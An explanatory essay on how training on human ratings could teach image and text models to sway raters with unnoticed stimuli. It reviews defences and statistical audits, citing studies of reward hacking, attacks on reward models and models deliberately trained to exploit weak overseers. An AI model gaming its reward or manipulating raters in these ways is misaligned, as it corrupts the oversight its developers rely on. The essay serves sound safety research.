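JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. Suppose it rounds to the nearest multiple of 10. If a fine wave has a strength of 1 in the original image and 3 after a perturbation, both round to 0 and the perturbation vanishes. This happens often because adversarial perturbations often consist of faint, fine detail, according to *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). But if a perturbation raises a stronger wave from 24 to 26, the rounded value jumps from 20 to 30. Compression therefore tends to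 erase faint detail that was nearly absent from the original, but it can preserve or enlarge changes to the image's main features. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016), recompression often undid small perturbations made with a simple method but failed against larger ones.

Cropping and resizing instead move the pattern. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) cut 30 random crops from each perturbed image, enlarged them, and averaged a network's predictions. This raised the network's accuracy on perturbed images from near zero to 40–60%, compared with a maximum of about 76% on clean images. The attacker knew everything about the network but did not know the images would be cropped.

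An attacker who knows about the alterations can include them in the search, using a method that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes resulting examples that still worked after rescaling, rotation and added noise. Veerabadran and colleagues made their images this way, so modest resizing or rotation probably wouldn't remove the small effects they found in people.

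Training on ratings has no attacker, but it could still find patterns that survive random alteration. If raters always see randomly altered images, only those patterns earn a reward. Random alteration would still make the search harder. If a pattern survives only a quarter of the alterations, its average effect is a quarter as large, and training needs 16 times as many comparisons to find it. This is why it matters that the alteration varies. *Shield* (2018), a defence for classifiers, picks one of four compression levels at random for each block of the image, so a pattern can't be tuned to one particular setting.

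Adding random noise looks less promising, because most of its effect cancels out. If effects simply add up, a computed pattern with changes of 2 levels in a 256 by 256 image still moves a network's score about 110 times as far as random noise with a typical size of 8 levels. Human vision might respond differently, since enough noise hides fine detail.

These alterations lower image quality. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that heavy compression makes classifiers less accurate on clean images, while light compression often leaves perturbations in place. Raters would also be judging worse pictures than users receive, and could no longer reward sharpness or fine texture. The developer would have to give the reward model the altered images too. Otherwise, training could use the reward model's gradients to add faint patterns that no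 rater had judged. No published experiment appears to have tested whether compression or cropping removes a perturbation's effect on people.

For text, a developer could strip headings and bold type, or have another model paraphrase each answer before a person rates it. This would remove influences that depend on layout or exact wording, but an invented statistic would remain. Paraphrasing would also hide the tone and tact that developers most need people to judge, and the paraphrasing model might correct mistakes or add new ones.

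The closest evidence comes from reward models rather than human raters. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a reward model to score an answer and its paraphrase similarly. They then tried to make the model prefer bad answers to good ones by making small edits to the bad answers, such as adding typos and repeating words. This worked 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a reward model without the paraphrase training.

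### Showing each rater very little

Christiano's more drastic remedy, in 2016, was a group of evaluators that is harder to mislead than any of its members. He called the problem of building one *security amplification*. If one member of a group occasionally misjudges by chance, the others can outvote them. But if a misleading argument would convince a particular person, it would also convince ten copies of that person, so a vote among them wouldn't correct the error.

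He proposed breaking a large question into small ones and giving each to a different person, who sees only a fragment of the input or an abstract description of it. Someone might know only that they are dealing with a sentence made of certain words, and could ask other people about each word without ever reading the sentence. If every fragment is simpler than the simplest misleading input, nobody will see a misleading input. Researchers call this approach *low-bandwidth oversight*.

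The approach depends on how small the fragments must be. Christiano imagined hiring people to look for inputs that mislead a careful, well-briefed evaluator, though he did not run such a search. One person trying an input every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 in a year. He thought ten people who chose promising inputs instead of random ones could easily do the equivalent of testing 100 million random inputs, and he would have been surprised if any of those misled the evaluator. He guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would be fairly safe and 10³⁰ fairly unsafe, but did not know where in between the danger would begin.

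William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, worked out roughly how much a person could see within these limits.

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

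A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so a faint pattern spread across it could not reach a rater who saw only 24 of them. With 10⁸ possible inputs, a developer could have people judge every one in advance, which would take about 400 years of full-time work at 30 seconds each. Saunders pointed out that a table of their answers could then replace the rater. This is probably the strongest protection proposed against a stimulus that raters don't notice.

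The main objection is that people rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and they can use it only when they see the whole task. Wei Dai gave the example of a good translator, who reads the whole sentence and may not be able to explain why one phrasing is right. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that a group working from fragments might be reduced to recommending a dictionary. He hoped that such a group could still reason about any subject, given enough steps, and learn to use outside experts safely. Saunders replied that the AI would then no longer be learning to reason from people, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason. This made Saunders more nervous about the approach. Christiano later added that his particular way of splitting up inputs can't work on its own.

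The objection is nearly decisive for ordinary ratings, because nobody can tell from 24 pixels whether a picture is appealing, or from ten words whether a reply is tactful. Undetected errors could also become more common, because a rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that it contradicts another. A milder restriction may be practical for factual accuracy, where raters could check each claim separately without seeing the confident prose around it.

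### Changing how raters judge

Giving raters more time should help most with undetected errors and is less likely to help with the other kinds of influence. Faint perturbations shifted people's choices even when they could look for as long as they liked. In the study of attractive faces, Mannering and colleagues found that participants who took longer over the survey tended to favour attractive faces less, but the trend was not statistically significant. Slower participants may also have been more careful to begin with. Doubling the time per comparison also halves the number of comparisons a developer gets for the same money.

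There is better evidence for giving raters more specific instructions. Asking people to rank faces by image fidelity instead of aesthetic preference significantly reduced the bias towards attractive faces (p = 0.028), but did not remove it. The practical gain looks small. In simulated contests between attractive AI-generated faces and less attractive real ones, the AI faces led by about 131 Elo points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity instruction, equivalent to winning about 68% and 66% of comparisons.

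Raters could also explain themselves before they choose. The reward model with the weakest preference for attractive faces was trained on data from people who described each image in writing and gave it numerical ratings before ranking it. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this may have focused the raters on image quality and slowed them down. But the raters' instructions also put less weight on personal taste, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The experiment with self-help tapes showed that written reasons are a poor way to discover what swayed someone, though writing them may still change the judgment.

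A developer who knows about a bias can correct the scores afterwards. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each image's score according to how attractive the face was, using 1,000 images to set the size of the correction. They tested this on four reward models and five image generators. Before the correction, correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and afterwards none was above 0.11. The method requires somebody to name the feature and measure it, so it can't correct for a pattern nobody has identified.

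An AI critic, a model that points out possible flaws in an output, could greatly reduce undetected errors, because a rater who would need an hour to find a bug may need only a minute to confirm one. But it does little about an influence that neither the rater nor the critic recognises. The critic can also sway the rater, and if its developer trains it on how helpful people find its criticism, training rewards it for doing so, as it does any other model trained on ratings.

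In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Inspired by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Christiano tried a small version with people. Two debaters disagreed about what an image showed and supported their claims with simpler ones. One might say the animal was a cat because it had pointed ears. They continued until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

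When debaters argue about an image, a judge who sees only one pixel can't be swayed by faint patterns in the image, but can still be swayed by what the debaters say. Training that rewards debaters for winning will reinforce whatever sways the judge. An opponent can expose a false claim or a misleading argument, but can't warn the judge about an influence that neither debater has noticed.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

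Developers often collect several ratings of the same output. This helps when raters make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much it helps. They wrote it for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. If each of $J$ raters makes errors of the same typical size, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their ratings is only as accurate as the average of

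$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

raters with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four AI judges were worth only about 1.5.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. Suppose every rater has a 52% chance of preferring the output with a certain feature, and the two outputs are otherwise equal. The majority of 101 raters will choose that output about 66% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters about 90% of the time. If the developer records only the majority's choice, a barely detectable preference becomes a strong one before training begins. Recording the share of votes avoids this amplification, but the training data still contain a more precise measurement of the bias than a single rater would provide.

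Disagreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab prove that ratings alone can't distinguish a better output from one that every rater overrates by the same amount, because both get the same scores. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as an audit or an automatic test.

A more varied group of raters helps if the influence depends on culture, language or expertise, since fewer of them will be susceptible to it. It would help much less if the influence exploits a quirk of human vision that nearly everyone has.

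### Limiting how far the policy can move

A stronger KL penalty holds back unnoticed features along with visible ones, but making a faint feature more frequent can add very little to the KL divergence if the feature is already common. If a feature appears in half of the answers and wins 52% of comparisons, the best policy with β at 0.1 uses it in 69% of answers, which adds only about 0.07 to the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 units of divergence in one experiment, enough for more than 130 independent features of this kind.

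Stopping training early has a similar effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The scores the large model gave the policies rose at first, then fell as the policies began to exploit mistakes in the smaller models. A KL penalty kept the policies closer to the starting model, but it did not improve the large model's scores at any given distance from that starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

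Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They found that the improvement in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this in a simplified model. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model that again stood in for people, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

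The formula suggests allowing a divergence of roughly $\log M$, which is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons and 15 for 5 million. Going further brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model. By the same formula, a developer who allows only a quarter of this divergence gives up half of the improvement.

Neither experiment shows how to protect against a bias in the raters, because both used a large reward model to define true quality, as Wolf and colleagues did. If real raters shared a bias, their ratings would keep rising and give no sign of when to stop optimising.

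A tight KL limit can also favour crude tricks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Policies with a tight KL limit relied more on simple features such as length. Such a limit therefore makes sense when faint patterns are a bigger worry than padding.

The penalty can fail if a reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. It only has to produce a few outputs with huge scores slightly more often. The reward models they tested did not seem to have errors of this kind. A reward model that followed people's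 choices exactly would also be fairly safe, because even a trick that won 999 comparisons in 1,000 would add only 6.9 to the reward.

### Using several reward models

A developer can make the reward harder to exploit instead of restraining the policy. One way is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, so that an output has to exploit errors in most of them to get an undeservedly high score.

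Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random starting points and the order of their data, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles of five beat single reward models, and worked best when the members came from separately trained language models. Such ensembles need a lot of compute, because training a language model from scratch takes far more than fitting a reward model to ratings.

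Some exploits scored well with every reward model in the ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers. Hong and colleagues likewise found that combining several reward models only partly prevented exploits in image generators. They got better results by adding a reward model they had trained to penalise visible faults, such as duplicated limbs.

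An ensemble of reward models gives almost no protection against a bias in the raters. Its members all learn from the same people, so if raters prefer the response with a certain feature in 52% of comparisons, each accurate member will reward that feature.

### Training reward models against attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) developed Adv-RM, a three-step method that searches for a reward model's mistakes and corrects them.

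1. Train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. Add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better.
3. Train the reward model again from scratch, and repeat the whole process once.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people check 50 answers for each. The people agreed that the attack had produced a worse answer in 79–100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

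They then tested the full method on smaller reward models. Policies trained against the corrected versions kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before quality declined. In a simulated test, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The process took 672 hours of computing on an A100 chip, three times as much as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 attack answers made the results worse.

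The method finds a mistake only if the second reward model disagrees with the first, so it can miss errors that all the reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. A bias that both models learned from human raters is one such error.

Tamber and colleagues later combined four types of adversarial training, which used small typing errors, swapped word fragments, inserted sentences, and slight changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. They tested the resulting reward model by editing each bad answer for up to 512 rounds.

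| Attack | Success against an ordinary reward model | Success after combined training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors, and repeated, deleted or swapped words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word fragments swapped with the help of the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Words swapped for plausible alternatives | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| An unrelated sentence inserted into a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% |

An attack in the first three rows succeeded if the edited bad answer outscored a good one, while an attack in the last row succeeded if the extra sentence raised the score at all. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. When Tamber and colleagues used a larger reward model of the same kind for RLHF, an AI judge preferred the resulting policy in about 46% of comparisons and the policy from ordinary training in 39–43%, with the rest tied. They stress that no method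 made a reward model fully robust to any of the attacks.

For images, adversarially training the reward model could help more directly. An image model would most plausibly learn to add an unnoticed stimulus by following the reward model's gradients, and if the reward model ignored faint patterns, adding them would not raise the score. But the experiments with robust networks suggest that any changes that still raised the score would probably be larger and more meaningful to people, and therefore more likely to sway them, though also easier to see.

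### Rewards that do not depend on raters

Tone, flattery and faint patterns can't sway an automatic check, such as a program's tests, so they can't influence the part of the reward that the check covers. But the check can be incomplete. Wen and colleagues trained a policy to write programs that pass two easy tests, and those programs often failed the remaining tests. A developer therefore needs thorough tests that the policy can't see or change.

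Such checks exist for only some qualities. A program can verify that a picture contains three apples or that a sign is spelled correctly, but not that the picture is beautiful or that a condolence letter is kind. Developers can combine checks with human ratings, so that raters decide less of the total reward. Raters are then left to judge mostly taste and tone, where people find it hardest to say why they prefer one output to another.

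## Testing whether ratings are being swayed

A developer who suspects that training has taught a model to sway its raters can test this directly, because the developer controls what the raters see. The test is to remove the suspect feature from some of the model's outputs and measure whether people then like them less. Most of the difficulty is statistical. An effect of one or two percentage points is easy to miss, and a difference that small can also appear by chance. Showing that people can't perceive the cause of an effect takes more data than showing that the effect exists.

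### A paired audit

Suppose a developer has trained an image generator on human ratings and wonders whether some very fine detail in its pictures is raising their ratings. The developer can test for this in three steps.

1. Generate several thousand pictures and make a second version of each without the fine detail, for example by smoothing away variation only a pixel or two wide.
2. Show both versions side by side, in random order, to raters who had no part in the training. Ask which picture is better, without saying how the two differ.
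3. Show the same pairs to a separate group, explain the alteration, and ask them to pick the altered version.

Say that raters prefer the version with the detail in 51.2% of 20,000 comparisons. If they were really indifferent, the measured share would typically miss 50% by one standard error, which is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0035$$

or 0.35 percentage points. The result is 1.2 points above 50%, or 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 1,400 audits.

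This calculation treats every comparison as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If 200 raters make 100 comparisons each, and their individual preferences for the detail vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error rises to 0.5 points. The same result is then only 2.4 standard errors from chance, compared with 3.2 if 2,000 raters make ten comparisons each. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) allowed for this by treating each person's ratings as a cluster in its analysis of 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people.

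Smoothing can also make a picture look slightly dull, so raters might prefer the untouched version of almost any image. The developer therefore needs to repeat the comparison with pictures from the model as it was before training on ratings. If raters prefer the untouched versions of those pictures 51.2% of the time too, the audit provides no evidence that the training caused the preference. This control requires more comparisons, because the difference between two estimates is less certain than either estimate alone. With 20,000 comparisons for each model, a difference of 1.2 points is only 2.4 standard errors. Getting back to 3.4 takes 40,000 for each.

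*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar design for text, used to test whether reward models rely too heavily on certain features. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. People then compared 100 pairs for each feature. A hundred pairs are enough to detect a preference of roughly 64%, but an audit for faint influences needs far more.

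### Whether people can tell the versions apart

Now suppose that the second group picks the altered version correctly in 50.4% of 2,000 trials. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 48.2% to 52.6%. People may be guessing, but they may also be detecting the detail at least as well as it sways them, so the test cannot show that the difference is invisible.

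As in the research on masked words, the developer has to compare the two results on one scale. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) shows why, using a study of lie detection. People in the study judged who was lying no better than chance (49.6%), yet reacted faster to words such as "deceitful" after a glimpse of a liar. The researchers concluded that people detect lies better unconsciously. But when other researchers used the reaction times to guess who was lying, they were right 50.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than the direct judgments.

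In the paired audit, the two tests can be compared directly because both are choices between the same two pictures. Someone who guessed that the picture a rater preferred was the untouched one would be right 51.2% of the time. That is 0.8 points above the 50.4% detection rate, with a standard error of 1.2, so there is no evidence that the detail sways people more than they can detect it. If the true rates are 51.2% for preference and 50% for detection, the developer needs about 27,000 trials of each test for an 80% chance of showing a difference.

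The discrimination test should also make detection as easy as possible. People need unlimited time and some practice trials that show the right answers. Without the practice, they may see a difference but not know which version was altered. Someone who picks the wrong version 60% of the time can tell the two apart as well as someone who is right 60% of the time, but their average score would be 50%, the same as guessing. The developer therefore needs enough trials from each person to spot consistent mistakes.

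Asking about one picture at a time can make people look worse at detection than they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people detected 42% of the images altered with a budget of 16 and wrongly flagged 2% of the untouched ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Under standard signal detection theory, the same people would pick the altered version about 90% of the time if they saw both side by side. With a budget of 8, where they wrongly flagged 7% of the untouched images, they would pick it about 73% of the time.

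### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed procedure for measuring whether people notice changes to images. The procedure is meant for attacks that have no limit on how far each pixel can change. Some of these recolour parts of a photograph, and others use an image generator to redraw it.

Participants first take a colour-blindness test and must then identify the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each person who passes rates 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six extra images are attention checks. The analysis allows for differences between people and between images.

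Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference between the ratings of real and altered images would not show that the changes are invisible. They treat an average difference of up to 0.2 points as negligible, and an attack passes only if the data rule out a larger one. They tested six attacks with 346 participants in total, and none passed. Participants rated the most convincing altered images −0.5 on average, and the same participants rated real photographs 0.6.

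Even passing this test would not be enough for a rating audit. Individual ratings in the study had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points, so with a difference of 0.2 points, people could pick the altered image about 55% of the time in a forced choice. That is well above the 51.2% at which the hypothetical detail sways raters.

Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether changes that fool many networks are harder for people to notice. For each altered image, they counted how many of four other networks it fooled and compared this with how real it looked to people. The correlations for the six attacks ranged from −0.16 to 0.08, so the number of networks an image fooled did not predict how real people found it. They tried 15 standard formulas for image quality as well, and none reliably matched people's ratings across the attacks. A developer who wants to know whether a change is visible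 therefore has to ask people.

### Testing many features at once

A developer will usually have more than one suspected feature to test. Testing 200 features at the usual 5% significance level would flag about ten of them by chance, even if none affected ratings. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 200 features, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.7, so the 51.2% result, at 3.4, no longer passes. To have an 80% chance of confirming an effect that small, the developer would need about 35,000 comparisons per feature, or seven million in all.

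The developer can collect fewer new ratings by splitting the work into a search and a confirmation. It can look for all 200 features in ratings the company already has, choose the ten most promising, and run paired audits on those with fresh raters and new pictures. Correcting for only ten tests lowers the threshold to 2.8 standard errors, so about 23,000 comparisons per feature are enough. The developer must leave the earlier ratings out of the final analysis, because the features that looked strongest in the search probably did so partly by luck. It also helps to write down the planned tests in advance, as Chen and colleagues did for their main hypotheses.

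A developer could instead start with just one audit that removes all of the fine detail. If raters prefer the untouched pictures, the developer can restore half of the features at a time to narrow down the cause. This takes fewer tests at the start, but it will miss features whose effects cancel out.

Somebody still has to suspect a feature before anyone can test it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how long this can take, even when a habit is easy to see. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the investigation, which found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company found the main cause only months later, by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the two words. A reward meant to encourage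 a "nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI compared outputs that happened to differ rather than edited versions of the same text, so other playful wording may have contributed to the higher scores. The comparison also tested a reward signal rather than human raters. The same method would work on stored human ratings, as an easy way to choose features for a paired audit.

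### What nameable features leave unexplained

A developer can also measure how well features that people can name predict ratings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for seven datasets of choices between chatbot answers or forum replies. For each dataset, they trained a small network to find 32 ways paired responses tend to differ, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model then described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers kept only descriptions that reliably matched what the network had found.

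These features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the choices scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The missing third may come from ordinary features that the method overlooked, or from features that matter only for some prompts, so it is not evidence of a hidden influence. Chen and colleagues left even more unexplained. Their 12 text features, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen together accounted for only 26% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Much of the rest probably reflects what the answers said and how inconsistently people rate.

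A developer can estimate how inconsistent raters are by having them rate some pairs twice. If different raters also agree on choices that no named feature predicts, something in the outputs must be causing the agreement. It could be an unnoticed influence or a real improvement that nobody thought to list. These pairs are a good place to look for the responsible feature, but only an audit that changes a suspected feature can test whether it causes the agreement.

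A small remainder isn't reassuring either, because faint influences add almost nothing to the accuracy of predicting raters' choices. If named features already predict 67% of choices, adding a feature that wins 52% of otherwise equal comparisons raises that to only about 67.04%.

People may also be unaware of how a feature they can name affects them. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues studied, length was more strongly associated with the score than any other feature they measured, although the survey of people's priorities had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. If the length itself created that impression, it would be an unnoticed influence. But some people evidently knew their own taste, since those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations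 gave length less weight. Movva and colleagues likewise found that 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% when the features were randomly chosen from those that did not distinguish them. Neither study edited the answers, so the results show which features are associated with high ratings, not which ones cause them.

Correcting for one feature can shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together. If a developer stops rewarding length, training may push the model more toward flattery and expressed confidence. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each fix.

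### Changing the conditions and the question

When an audit finds a preference, the developer can learn more about it by varying the conditions. If the effect disappears when raters take longer, it probably works through first impressions. If it appears on only some screens, it may depend on how those screens scale or sharpen an image. If it appears in only some groups of raters, it may reflect their culture or expertise.

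These comparisons also need large samples. If the developer splits 20,000 comparisons evenly among four kinds of screen, a true preference of 51.2% has only about a 40% chance of reaching significance on any one kind. The developer therefore has to test the difference between screens directly instead of checking each screen for significance.

None of these variations can show whether the preference is a mistake, because fine texture may make a picture nicer to look at, even for people who couldn't say why. A better test is to ask raters about something the detail can't affect, such as which of two pictures follows the prompt more closely. Smoothing away variation one pixel wide doesn't change whether a picture contains three apples. If raters still say the untouched version follows the prompt better, the detail is distorting their judgment.

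Measuring only the model's outputs can't answer these questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for example, proposes an audit for biases caused by raters' state when they judge. Its pilot study measures features of models' responses, such as how often they open by acknowledging an emotion, but doesn't test whether raters' state caused any of the differences in those features.

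### Comparing ratings with independent measures

Another warning sign is a rating that keeps rising during training while independent measures of quality stay flat. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of a model's answers although its accuracy barely improved. A developer can check for this pattern by saving copies of the model throughout training and testing each one with automatic checks and with experts who have plenty of time. A judge model trained on human ratings would not count as independent. Training must never reward high scores on the independent tests, or the model may learn to exploit those too.

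The gap could have an innocent explanation, because an answer may become clearer or kinder without becoming more accurate, and a test of accuracy would miss this. The comparison is also too coarse to reveal a faint influence. A feature that wins 52% of comparisons adds about 14 Elo points. The image generator that Ban and colleagues trained gained 69 points in total, so detecting such a feature would mean distinguishing a real improvement of 69 points from one of 55, and no independent measure of how good a picture looks is that precise.

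Running the paired audit on the saved copies is more sensitive. If training is reinforcing the detail, raters' preference for the untouched versions should grow from earlier copies to later ones.

### Training a model to exploit its overseer

A developer can also stress-test the rating process by training a model to exploit it. This requires a weak overseer, such as a rater with little time, and a stronger one, such as an expert with good tools. The model gets extra reward for outputs that the weak overseer rates highly and the stronger one does not. If it can't find many such outputs, a model in ordinary training is less likely to find them by accident.

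Researchers have tried this with language models in a simple word game, where computer programs with known flaws acted as overseers. The extra incentive often made the models play much worse while the flawed overseer's score hardly fell, so the flaws were easier to see than with ordinary training. They also let models help the overseer by defending or criticising an answer. This help could compensate for an overseer that skipped part of the work, but not for one whose final judgment was biased, as a rater's would be under an influence they didn't notice.

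This test is harder to run for a stimulus that people don't notice, because experts may have the same visual weakness as raters. The developer could instead keep the content of each picture fixed, let the model change only details that people fail to find in a discrimination test, and measure whether ratings rise. A rise would mean that such details can sway raters, but the developer would still need a paired audit to learn whether ordinary training had produced any. If ratings don't rise, the search may have missed details that would sway raters, because a search that relies on human choices can cover very little of the fine detail in an image.
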